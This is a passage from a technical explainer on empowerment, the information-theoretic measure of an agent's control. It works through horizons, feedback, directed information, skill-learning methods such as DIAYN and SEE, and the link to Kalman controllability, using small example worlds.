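The result can also come at a random time. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, and also replace fixed sequences with policies that react to the state. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the measure looks. In the version used in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), the chance of looking exactly k steps ahead is

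(1 − γ) γ^{k−1}

The average is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 2 steps when γ is 0.5 and 20 steps when γ is 0.95. Ji and colleagues also include the current state as a possible result, which makes their average one step shorter. States count for less the more distant they are, but there is no sharp cut-off.

The random timing adds uncertainty even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an observer sees the corridor agent after either one step or two, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. An agent that starts in cell 3 and goes left twice is equally likely to be seen in cell 2 or cell 1. The agent's capacity is log 3.5 = 1.81 bits, between the one-step value of 1.58 and the two-step value of 2.32. To attain this capacity, the agent must be seen in each end cell a quarter as often as in each of the three middle cells.

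Most of the comparison methods in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* measure only how much information a single action gives about the randomly timed state. The agent's later actions follow its recorded behaviour and add to the uncertainty about the result. In n-step empowerment, the later actions are part of the input and add to the agent's control.

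### How far ahead to look

Changing the horizon can change which states come out best. In the corridor, the values in bits are:

| Steps | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

With one step, only walls right next to the agent affect the measure, so cells 2 and 3 score the same. With two steps, the middle cell scores highest. With four steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so it has as much control as this corridor allows. But every cell then scores log 5, so the measure is useless for deciding where to go.

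Klyubin and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern in their ten-by-ten maze. The gap between the best and worst cells was 1.32 bits with one step, 2.12 with two, 2.06 with five and 1.91 with ten. With ten steps, the best cell scored 6.41 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits for 100 cells. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same score.

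n-step empowerment can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of actions, or the logarithm of the number of states the agent can distinguish. If empowerment reaches either limit in every state, it can't be used to rank them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful and all-knowing that they could only interact meaningfully with the world through limited beings. They left open the question of how limited an agent should be.

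In a larger world, the values keep growing with the horizon, but slowly. On an unlimited open grid, an agent that can stay still or move in four directions can reach 4k cells that are exactly k moves away. Since it can also wait, the number of cells it can reach within n steps is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

The agent can reach 5 cells (2.32 bits) in one step, 13 (3.70 bits) in two, 61 (5.93 bits) in five and 221 (7.79 bits) in ten. When the number of steps is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of reachable cells and so adds about 2 bits. The number of action sequences grows much faster, to almost 10 million at ten steps, so long horizons take a lot of computation.

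Empowerment grows so regularly with the horizon on an empty grid that anything unusual within reach stands out. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. More than five cells from the box, the agent had the usual 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocked some routes and lowered the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent could push the box and see where it went, each combination of agent and box positions counted as a separate result, and the value rose as high as 7.79 bits, about the same as ten-step empowerment on an empty grid. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the measure's foresight and note that the value jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something the agent can manipulate.

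The horizon therefore has to be long enough to include the features that matter, but short enough that the measure still differs between states and can be computed in practice. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares several kinds of agent in an arena divided into rooms, where an agent can have nine actions in a cell. It uses a horizon of five steps for the empowerment agent, so that the agent can look into other rooms while the calculation remains manageable. Nine actions at every step would give 59,049 sequences.

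Using a discount factor still requires choosing how much weight to give later states. Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment in grid worlds where a narrow door joins two halves of a room. In one layout, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half with γ = 0.5, but at the door with γ = 0.95.

### When looking further ahead lowers the value

In the corridor, a longer horizon never lowers the value, because the agent can always use the extra step to stay where it is. The same is true in any world where the agent has an action that reliably leaves the state unchanged, but without such an action, the value can fall as the horizon grows.

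Suppose that at every step the lamp with the working button has a one-in-ten chance of also switching by itself. Over one step, the agent has 0.53 bits of control, as in the slippery cell. Over more steps, the accidental switches accumulate, and only whether their total is odd or even matters. The chance that it is odd is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches 1/2 as the number of steps n grows. Control falls to 0.32 bits over two steps, 0.08 over five and less than 0.01 over ten. This loss occurs only because the agent can't observe the lamp between actions. If it could check the lamp just before its last action, it would keep 0.53 bits over any number of steps.

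Noise doesn't always stop the measure from growing with n. On a long open line where an agent sometimes slips by one cell, the distance it can cover grows in proportion to n, while the uncertainty about its position grows roughly with the square root of n. So the number of destinations an observer can tell apart still grows, but more slowly than without noise.

Control can also end for good in an *absorbing state*, which an agent can enter but never leave. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death this way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect and empowerment is zero. Suppose the corridor agent has a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. It survives n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ, and an observer can then read its position without error, so its empowerment is

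E_n(s) = 0.9ⁿ log |R_n(s)|

where R_n(s) includes only the living states. Starting from cell 3, the value is 1.43 bits for one step, 1.88 for two, 1.69 for three, 1.52 for four and 0.81 for ten. At first the agent gains more from the extra cells than it loses to the risk of death. After two steps it has no new cells to gain, and only the risk keeps growing.

An absorbing state need not lower the agent's value if the agent can avoid it. Suppose cell 5 is a pit with no way out, and the agent faces no other danger. Its two-step value in cell 3 is still 2.32 bits, because falling into the pit is one of five distinguishable outcomes that the agent can choose. Fencing off the pit would remove that option and lower the value to log 4 = 2 bits.

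## What changes when the agent can react along the way?

An agent with an open-loop plan carries it out whatever happens. A *closed-loop* policy lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. In a world without chance, being able to react doesn't change what the agent can bring about, because the starting state and the agent's plan already determine every later observation. When outcomes depend partly on chance, all of an agent's control may come from its ability to react.

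### A coin between two actions

Suppose an agent acts twice, and its first action, A_0, has no effect. A fair coin then lands on 0 or 1, and the result is the state S_1, which the agent can see. The second action, A_1, is also 0 or 1, and the final state is

S_2 = A_1 XOR S_1

This is the working lamp button again, with a coin deciding whether the lamp is lit just before the agent can press.

An agent that fixes its actions in advance must choose A_1 without knowing how the coin landed. The final state S_2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether A_1 is 0 or 1, so the agent's actions carry 0 bits of information about S_2, however it chooses them. An agent that sees the coin first can decide the final state. To get the result Z, it sets A_1 = Z XOR S_1, which guarantees that S_2 = Z. Since Z can be 0 or 1, the agent has 1 bit of control.

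The bit is the information that the agent's choice of policy gives about the final state. The actions alone still give no information about the final state if Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the agent then presses half the time whichever result it wants. For this reason, information theorists treat the whole rule for reacting as the input. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, in *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, call such a rule a *strategy*, which gives the next input for each message and each record of feedback so far. The coin game has four strategies for the last action. Always choosing 0 and always choosing 1 leave the result to chance, copying the coin always gives 0, and doing the opposite always gives 1. Methods for learning skills also use a code to select a policy.

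Recording the whole trajectory recovers the bit even for an agent that can't react. Suppose the agent chooses A_1 in advance by tossing its own coin. An observer who sees both S_1 and S_2 can compute A_1 = S_1 XOR S_2, so the actions carry 1 bit of information about the trajectory. The agent still can't decide whether the lamp ends up lit.

The two agents leave identical records of states and actions. One picks its target Z at random and steers towards it, and the other never looks at the coin, but both press half the time after either result. No measure computed only from the states and actions can therefore identify which agent used the coin, because that also requires a record of Z.

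### When an action copies what the agent saw

Feedback can also make an agent's influence look larger than it is. Suppose the button is disconnected, so the coin stays as it fell and S_2 = S_1. The agent copies the coin, so A_1 = S_1. The actions share 1 bit of information each with the trajectory and with the final state alone, although they influence neither. Fixing the starting state doesn't remove this shared information, because the dependence arises after the start.

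Permuter and colleagues describe a longer version with a channel that flips each binary digit with probability 1/2. The output is a fair coin toss whatever the input, so the capacity is zero. But if each input equals the previous output, the mutual information between N inputs and N outputs is N − 1 bits, or 9 bits for ten uses. Maximising mutual information over policies that react to past outputs would therefore assign this useless channel a rate close to 1 bit per use.

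### Directed information

*Directed information* avoids this error. The information theorist James Massey gave it its name and definition in 1990, building on Hans Marko's work on two-way communication. With the starting state held fixed, it is

I(A_0, …, A_{n−1} → S_1, …, S_n | S_0) = Σ_{t=1}^{n} I(A_0, …, A_{t−1}; S_t | S_0, …, S_{t−1})

Each term measures how much information the actions before time t provide about the state at time t, given all the earlier states. For the agent that copies the coin, the first term is zero because A_0 is independent of the coin, and the second is zero because S_1 already determines S_2, so the directed information is 0 bits. With the button connected and the agent pressing it at random, the second term is 1 bit because the coin alone no longer determines the final state.

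To compare this with mutual information, we can use the chain rule to write the mutual information as a sum over time as well:

I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_1, …, S_n | S_0) = Σ_{t=1}^{n} I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_t | S_0, …, S_{t−1})

The only difference is that every term here includes all the actions, even those after S_t. If the agent fixed its sequence before the first step, the later actions may depend on the earlier ones but not on how chance turned out at time t. Once we know the earlier actions and states, the later actions add no information about S_t, so the two sums are equal. An agent that reacts can make its later actions depend on S_t, and mutual information then counts that dependence too.

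Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that mutual information is the sum of two directed parts, one from actions to later states and one from states to later actions. The excess is the second part, and for the agent that copies the coin it is the full 1 bit, while the first part is 0 bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses this second kind of influence to define an agent's plasticity.

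The calculation depends on pairing each action with the state that follows it. If we paired A_1 with S_1, the state that prompted it, we would wrongly assign the copying agent 1 bit. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, warns that researchers must specify this timing rather than infer it after making an estimate.

An agent can have control and still generate zero directed information. The agent that uses a working button to keep the lamp dark generates none, because the state determines its action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an agent pursuing a known goal by a deterministic policy always generates zero directed information, and they call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities". As with one-step control, we have to maximise over policies to find out what the agent could do.

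### Closed-loop empowerment

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, defined empowerment with feedback as this maximum:

max_π I(A_0, …, A_{n−1} → S_1, …, S_n | S_0 = s)

Here π ranges over the policies the agent may use, including those that react. Shannon proved that feedback can't raise the capacity of a channel without memory, where each output depends only on the current input. An agent's world usually has memory, because each action changes the state from which the next one starts. Capdepuy notes that Klyubin had already reached an equivalent quantity by adding an outside variable as the source of the information, without knowing of Massey's work.

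Capdepuy distinguishes context, which the agent knows before its first action, from feedback, which it learns while acting. He also asks whether later actions may depend directly on earlier ones. In the corridor, an agent that chooses its two actions independently cannot reach all five cells equally often. An agent that sees which cell it is in after the first move can, because it can tell from the cell which move it made.

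Capdepuy also gives a version for the final state. For two steps, with the starting state fixed, it is the largest value of

I(A_0; S_2) + I(A_1; S_2 | S_1, A_0)

This formula gives 1 bit in the coin game. It can exceed the capacity from strategies to the final state because its second term takes the intermediate state as known. The rest of the thesis uses no feedback over longer horizons, so it doesn't test how much these definitions change an agent's behaviour.

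Abel and colleagues use the trajectory definition, with observations in place of states. Their environment may depend on the whole history, so they don't assume that the agent observes the full state. They also maximize over a chosen class of agents, which can exclude policies that need more memory or computation than a particular agent has, and excluding policies can never raise the value.

They extend directed information to any two stretches of time, so that it can measure, for example, how actions two through four influence observations three through five. The extended measure holds fixed the actions and observations that came before both stretches. Otherwise, an early action that determined both a later action and a later observation could make the later action look influential.

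Abel and colleagues state that their measure reduces to the original empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues when the class contains only open-loop agents. In that case, it reduces to the open-loop measure for whole trajectories, but the original definition they give uses only the final state. In the coin game, the trajectory measure is 1 bit and the final-state measure is 0 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the trajectory form to a person who observes the state while a robot also acts. The robot follows a fixed policy, and they average over its actions to get the probabilities the person faces. The person's policy may depend on the whole history. They use the result as an upper limit on goal revelation, or how much a trajectory shows about the person's goal.

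They argue in two steps that this form is never smaller than open-loop empowerment for the final state. First, fixed action sequences are among the policies allowed in the maximum, and for those sequences directed information equals mutual information. Allowing reactions as well can't lower the maximum. Second, the trajectory contains the final state, so it tells at least as much about the actions. In symbols:

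max_closed I(A_0, …, A_{n−1} → S_1, …, S_n | S_0 = s) ≥ max_open I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_1, …, S_n | S_0 = s) ≥ max_open I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_n | S_0 = s)

The table below gives the values, in bits, for four small worlds. The closed-loop value for the final state is the capacity from the agent's strategy to that state. In the last world, a gust of wind carries the corridor agent to cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability, and the agent then makes one move.

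| World | Final state, open-loop | Final state, closed-loop | Trajectory, open-loop | Trajectory, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor from cell 3, two steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Coin game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp that also switches by itself one time in ten, five steps | 0.08 | 0.53 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Corridor with a gust | 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.29 |

After the gust, an agent that can't see where it landed has the most influence on the final state if it stays half the time and goes right half the time. An agent that can see has more options, such as making sure it ends in cell 2. Seeing the cell increases influence on the trajectory only slightly. The open-loop agent has to use the same action probabilities in both cells, while the closed-loop agent can use the best ones for each and gets 1.29 bits, the average of 1 and 1.58. Capdepuy's formula for the final state also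 gives 1.29 bits, slightly above the closed-loop capacity of 1.27.

Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios but require much more computation. The trajectory columns are consistent with that guess, but the final-state columns show that it can be badly wrong when chance events accumulate and the agent could correct for them. Results from four invented worlds can't show how common such cases are.

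### Adding up information step by step

The trajectory form has a computational advantage that the final-state form lacks. In the corridor, the neighbours' values weren't enough to work out how many cells the agent could reach in two steps. For trajectories, they are enough. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derived a recursion of the kind that reinforcement learning uses for rewards. A *Bellman equation* gives the value of a state as its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. In their version, the immediate reward is the information that one action provides about the next state:

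J_n(s) = I(A_0; S_1 | S_0 = s) + Σ_{s'} p(s' | s) J_{n−1}(s')

J_n(s) is the directed information over n steps from state s under a given policy, J_0 is zero, and p(s' | s) is the probability that s' follows s under that policy. The recursion adds up one-step information over the states the agent is likely to visit.

It relies on two assumptions. The agent must observe the full state, so that S_{t−1} and A_{t−1} fix the probabilities of S_t, and its policy must depend only on the current state. Earlier states and actions then add nothing once S_{t−1} is known, and each term of the directed information shrinks:

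I(A_0, …, A_{t−1}; S_t | S_0, …, S_{t−1}) = I(A_{t−1}; S_t | S_{t−1})

The first assumption does not hold in Belikov's XOR display. Both one-step values are zero, so a recursion over displays gives 0 bits, but directed information is 1 bit because its second term includes both actions.

The second assumption doesn't lower the maximum over a fixed number of steps, provided the policy may change from one step to the next. Suppose the best policy used its memory of earlier states. We could replace it with a policy that, at each step and in each state, takes every action as often as the original did on average. The replacement has the same probability of being in each state at each step, so the sum of the one-step terms is also the same. This sum equals the replacement's directed information but is an upper limit on the original's, because knowing earlier states can only reduce the uncertainty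 about the next one. The replacement therefore has at least as much directed information as the original.

We can therefore find the best value by working backwards from the last step. In the corridor, each move has only one possible result, so the recursion adds the numbers of trajectories. From cell 3, this gives the same 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 two-step trajectories as before. From cell 2, it gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 trajectories, so the value is 3 bits. The agent attains this value by first going left with probability 2/8, staying with probability 3/8 or going right with probability 3/8. If it maximized only the one-step value, it would use all three actions equally often, but over two steps it favours cells that leave it more choices.

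In a world without chance, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of trajectories. Tiomkin and Tishby describe it as the number of states that the agent can reach, but there are more trajectories than reachable states when several routes lead to the same state.

They also drop the time index to study an agent that acts forever with an unchanging policy. Their equation has no discount factor, so the total is infinite for any agent that keeps gaining information at a steady rate. The corridor agent can gain at least 1 bit at every step. We would need a fixed horizon, a discount factor or an average per step to get finite values.

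Tiomkin and Tishby tested the measure by looking for the best place for a firehouse in two simulated cities, one without walls and one with walls at right angles. They compared a map of maximal directed information with a map of each block's average shortest distance to all the others. The same block was best on both maps in the city without walls, and the two maps had similar patterns in the city with walls. They judged this similarity by eye, so the test doesn't show how well the measure would rank locations in general.

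The "unified" equation of the title concerns the opposite direction, from states to actions. It combines reward with the amount of information about the current state that the agent needs to choose its actions. In a simulated maze of 625 cells, the agent took a short route through a narrow door when reward had enough weight relative to information. With a tenth of that weight, it took a longer route. On the short route, it needed the most information at the entrance to the door, where it had to move most carefully.

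## Is it the control an agent could have or the control it exercises?

Over two steps, the corridor agent in cell 3 can exert up to 2.32 bits of control, but if it always stays put, its actions carry 0 bits of information about its future. The first figure is its *potential empowerment*, the most influence it could exert from that state. The second is its *effective empowerment*, the influence its actual behaviour exerts. Capdepuy distinguished the two in his thesis and called the second "actualized" empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues note that later work sometimes conflates the two, and they describe the difference as one between "being in control" and "actively exerting control".

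### Climbing the hill and running down it

Ji and colleagues define both quantities for *skills*. A skill is a policy selected by a code z, which the agent draws once at the start and keeps while it reacts to what it meets. Let π stand for the whole set of skills, Z for the code, and S_+ for the state at the random later time set by the discount factor γ. Effective empowerment is then

E_eff(π, s) = I^π(Z; S_+ | S_0 = s) = Σ_z p(z) D( p^π(s_+ | s, z) ‖ p^π(s_+ | s) )

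Each term compares where one skill leads with where the skills lead on average. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills can attain from the same state:

E_pot(s) = max_π E_eff(π, s)

Effective empowerment therefore depends on both the state and the agent's set of skills, while potential empowerment depends only on the state. For any set of learned skills, effective empowerment is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

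No amount of training can raise the potential empowerment of a given state, because only the world and the agent's body determine it. As Belikov points out, a policy can come closer to the capacity of the state it is in, or it can visit states where the capacity is high. An agent with the second aim needs no code. It follows an ordinary policy that maximises

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t E_pot(S_t) ]

Ji and colleagues illustrate the two aims with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. From the top, the robot can easily reach every side, but from the foot of one side it has to climb to reach another. A robot rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, leaving its control unused. A robot trained for effective empowerment from the top learns skills that take it down different sides, one for each code. It loses much of its control on the way down because it can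 easily reach fewer places from the bottom.

### Why the codes can be equally likely

Channel capacity is a maximum over how often the agent uses each input, but the maximum above is only over skills. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by drawing its codes uniformly if they come from a continuous range. Suppose z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that should press a button 40% of the time can press it whenever z is below 0.4. It can match any other probabilities by adjusting each policy's share of the range.

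An agent with only a few equally likely codes can divide its time between actions only in fixed shares. In the dark lamp example, a press lights the lamp only half the time because its wire may be broken. Ji and colleagues calculate that for a choice of this form, the best agent takes the uncertain action 2/5 of the time, which gives the 0.32 bits found earlier. An agent with two codes has to press half the time and gets 0.31 bits. With five codes, it could press 2/5 of the time by assigning two of them to pressing.

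### How an agent learns skills

Skill learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the agent's own behaviour. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z).
2. It acts on that code until the end of the run, choosing actions with probabilities π(a | s, z).
3. A classifier, usually a neural network, learns to recover the code from the states that the agent reached. Given the start and a later state, it assigns the code a probability q(z | s_0, s_+).
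4. The agent receives the reward log q(z | s_0, s_+) − log p(z), and adjusts its skills to earn more.

If there are eight equally likely codes, a blind guess has a 1/8 chance of being right. The reward is 3 bits when the classifier is certain of the right code, 2 bits when it gives that code a probability of 1/2, 0 at 1/8, and negative below that. The agent therefore gets the most reward when a skill leads to states that the other skills don't reach.

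The average reward can't exceed the effective empowerment of the skills, and the two are equal when the classifier's probabilities are exact. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, prove that alternating between computing an exact classifier and improving the skills never lowers the skills' effective empowerment from a fixed start. They credit Gregor and colleagues with earlier versions of the result and acknowledge that its assumptions fail once neural networks approximate the classifier and the skills.

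### What each method holds fixed

Methods differ in which states the classifier sees, and so in which information they maximise. Below, S is the state at some moment during the run and S' is the state one step later. *Scaling Empowered Agents* gives the objectives as follows:

- *Variational intrinsic control*, or VIC (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2017), maximises I(Z; S_τ | S_0), where S_τ is the state in which the skill ends. It holds the starting state fixed, so this is a form of effective empowerment.
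- DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), maximises I(Z; S) and holds nothing fixed.
- DADS, a method for "dynamics-aware" discovery of skills (Sharma and colleagues, 2020), maximises I(S'; Z | S) and holds the current state fixed.
- *Contrastive successor features*, or CSF (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), maximises I(Z; S, S'), the information in a state and its successor taken together. METRA (Park and colleagues, 2024) approximately does the same.

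*Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives DIAYN's full objective as I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z). The second term rewards the agent for keeping its actions random within each skill.

We can see what the conditioning changes by bending the corridor into a ring of five cells, starting the agent in a random cell, and giving it two equally likely codes. In one set of skills, the agent walks clockwise or anticlockwise for ever. In the other, it goes to cell 1 or cell 3 and stays there. The values below are in bits. The VIC column is for a skill that ends after 12 steps, and the last three columns are for a long run.

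| Skills | VIC: I(Z; S_τ given S_0) | DIAYN: I(Z; S) | DADS: I(S'; Z given S) | CSF: I(Z; S, S') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk clockwise or anticlockwise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to cell 1 or cell 3 and stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DIAYN's mutual information, I(Z; S), can't distinguish the two walkers, because each is equally likely to be in any cell. Only the direction of the next step reveals the code, and DADS measures that information with I(Z; S' | S). But DADS's measure is zero for the agent that stays put, because finding it in cell 1 already reveals its code and the next step adds no information. CSF's mutual information, I(Z; S, S'), includes both kinds of evidence, since by the chain rule I(Z; S, S') = I(Z; S) + I(Z; S' | S).

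VIC assigns a full bit to both sets of skills. The agent draws its code independently of its starting cell, so that cell carries no information about the code, and all the information must come from what the skill did afterwards. VIC distinguishes skills by the change they cause from a known start, whether they move the agent by a set number of cells or take it to a chosen cell.

### From telling skills apart to useful behaviour

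A skill can be easy to recognise but useless. Zhao and colleagues tested DIAYN on a simulated robot arm that was supposed to pick up an object. The arm rarely learned to lift the object and mostly pushed or flicked it with the gripper. They explain that the classifier's reward only encourages skills to differ, so the arm learned no skills until it touched the object, which seldom happened at first. They then trained an arm first with a reward for the mutual information between the gripper's position and the object's position, and then with DIAYN. This arm picked the object up and moved it to different places depending on the code. They base this comparison on videos and give no success rates for it.

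METRA and CSF restrict what the classifier can use. Their score for a code is z · (φ(s') − φ(s)), where φ is a learned function that assigns each state a point in space. The score measures how far the agent has moved in the direction z in that space, so an agent that stands still scores zero. Over a whole run, the scores add up to the distance between the first and last points along z. An agent that walks once around the ring therefore also scores zero, although its direction around the ring carries a full bit of information. The reward favours skills that keep moving in the direction z.

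The restriction matters because mutual information ignores distance. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* gives the effective empowerment of K equally likely skills in a deterministic, continuous world. It is γ log K if no two skills ever pass through the same state after the start, however close together their paths run. For eight skills with γ = 0.95, that is 2.85 bits. The paper therefore adds a fixed amount of noise to the actions, so that skills have to lead further apart before an observer can distinguish them.

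### Has anyone maximised potential empowerment at scale?

Skill-learning methods already work for simulated walking robots and for agents that see only images, but they usually train from a single starting state or slight variations of it. The agent then learns what it can do from there but not where it would be better off. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, to their knowledge, nobody had found a scalable way to maximise potential empowerment in high-dimensional worlds with continuous states.

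*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* points out that many estimators measure the control an agent has under its current policy, which may be far below the maximum. Its method uses recorded data to train skills that bring control closer to that maximum, then estimates each state's potential empowerment from those skills. The estimates are used to guide exploration in simulated goal-reaching tasks.

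*Scaling Empowered Agents* challenges the judgement more directly. It appeared in the same month as *The Geometry of Empowerment*, from the same four researchers with Joshua Lin and Alexandra Wingate. It presents a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies in one run. A "potential" policy moves the agent for the first 100 steps. The state the agent has reached becomes s_0, the agent draws a code, and a skill takes over for the remaining steps. The classifier and the skills learn as described above, except that the skills also receive s_0 as an input, which lets them adapt to many starting points. SEE scores a state by averaging the expected rewards of eight randomly drawn skills that start there, and this average is the potential policy's reward.

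Ji and colleagues tried SEE on four simulated tasks, which differ in the parts of the state that count as results:

| Task | What counts as a result | What the potential policy does | What the skills do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robot and a ball in a walled arena | All 42 state variables, including the ball's position | Walks to the centre and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| The same robot and ball | Only the ball's position | Walks up to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
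| Gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic, a survival game | The agent's inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Build, mine and craft further tools |

In the arena, the robot on the hill behaves this way. The agent first goes where it has many options and then uses them.

Craftax-Classic gives the agent 1,345 numbers to observe and 17 actions to choose from. After a billion steps, and without any reward from the game, SEE's agents completed 7 to 8 of its 22 achievements per run. Ji and colleagues report about 5.5 achievements as the best earlier result for an agent without external rewards, with the same amount of training.

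In the other three tasks, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two older methods that seek potential empowerment, VIM from 2015 and LatentGCE from 2021. Neither reached the centre of the arena. LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the agent could do less with it. Both methods disturbed the cubes without staying near them. The comparison has two weaknesses. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for the older methods themselves, because no complete version was public. Both older methods also measure open-loop control, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SEE's advantage comes from skills that can react rather than from the rest of its design.

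Ji and colleagues also removed parts of SEE to see which mattered. When the skills always began at the usual starting point instead of where the potential policy had stopped, the potential policy no longer reliably found the centre or the cubes. When a more flexible classifier replaced the one based on φ(s_+) − φ(s), the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, down from 539. When all 42 variables counted as results, the flexible classifier gave a higher estimate of empowerment but produced worse behaviour. So a rising estimate is weak evidence that an agent has gained control, which is why they also report distances and achievements.

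Holding the starting state fixed was difficult in practice. A classifier trained only on the states where skills began overfitted to them, and in the arena with all 42 variables it rewarded tiny movements that identified the code but achieved nothing. For the three robot tasks, SEE therefore trains its classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in a run. The earlier state in a pair may already reveal the code, as cell 1 did on the ring, so the classifier no longer learns exactly the conditional information in the definition. In Craftax-Classic, the properly conditioned version worked better, and the estimates collapsed without it.

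The judgement in *The Geometry of Empowerment* is out of date if a simulated robot with 42 state variables counts as high-dimensional. SEE seeks states with high estimated potential empowerment in continuous worlds where the older methods failed. It is unknown how close its estimates come to the true maximum, and they are lower bounds only if the networks that predict the skills' rewards are accurate. The robot versions also relabel stored experience with different codes and starting states. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another. In Craftax-Classic, the agents completed the most achievements, more than nine, with a simplified reward that encourages exploration but no longer estimates a lower bound on empowerment.

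## How does this relate to controllability in control theory?

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman introduced this definition around 1960. It classifies a system only as controllable or not, does not include chance, and sets no limit on how strong the inputs can be.

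Control theorists write x for the state and u for the action, which they call the input. Kalman's definition is easiest to check for a linear system:

x' = Mx + Bu

Here x is a list of d numbers and x' is its value one step later. The matrix M describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes how the input enters. A cart on a frictionless track is a simple example. Its state consists of its position and velocity, and the input is a push:

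position' = position + velocity
velocity' = velocity + u

One push changes the cart's velocity but doesn't affect its position one step later. Two pushes can set both position and velocity. If the cart starts at rest at position 0, it ends at position u_0 with velocity u_0 + u_1, so pushes of 1 and −1 bring it to a stop at position 1. Controllability is therefore a property of sequences of actions, and controlling the cart takes at least two actions.

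Kalman's *rank test* generalises this. The last input changes the final state by B times its size, the one before by MB, the one before that by M²B, and so on. The system is controllable exactly when the columns of the matrix

[B, MB, …, M^{d−1}B]

span all d dimensions, which means that the matrix has rank d. Inputs from further back add no new directions. For the cart, B = (0, 1) and MB = (1, 1), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart passes. Two identical carts that always receive the same push fail, because no push can affect the distance between them.

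The *controllability Gramian* turns this yes-or-no answer into a matter of degree:

W_n = Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} (M^k B)(M^k B)ᵀ

W_n has full rank exactly when n inputs can move the final state in every direction. Shifting the final state by z from where the system would have drifted requires inputs whose squared sizes sum to at least zᵀW_n⁻¹z. For the resting cart, moving it by 1 and stopping it requires a sum of 2 in two steps, but only ½ in three, with pushes of ½, 0 and −½.

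### Adding chance

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd extended Kalman's definition to stochastic systems with a finite number of states. They call a system *perfectly controllable* at a state s if, for every possible next state, some action leads there with certainty. They prove that this holds exactly when some probability distribution over actions in s gives every next state a positive probability and makes what they call the *control loss*, H(S_1 | A_0, S_0 = s), zero. The control loss is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. When it isn't zero, they measure the degree of control by I(A_0; S_1 | S_0 = s), the quantity that one-step empowerment maximises.

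Their theorem implies that, with K possible states, the capacity at s reaches its upper limit of log K exactly when the system is perfectly controllable there. To reach log K, the agent must make all K states equally likely and have no control loss, which satisfies both conditions. Conversely, if each state has an action that leads to it with certainty, the agent can reach log K by using one such action per state equally often. If we count a whole sequence of actions as one action, the five-cell corridor is perfectly controllable from every cell in four steps, and every cell scores log 5. In one step, it isn't perfectly controllable from any cell.

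Touchette and Lloyd hold the current state fixed here because the action that leads to a given result depends on that state, as with the working lamp button. The lamp is perfectly controllable even if the agent can't see it, but the agent then doesn't know which action will give the result it wants.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) instead treats the starting state as unknown and does not condition on it. It measures how much a controller reduces uncertainty about the state, H(S_0) − H(S_1). Its main theorem is that feedback can improve on the best open-loop reduction by at most I(S_0; A_0), the information about the state that the controller has gathered and used.

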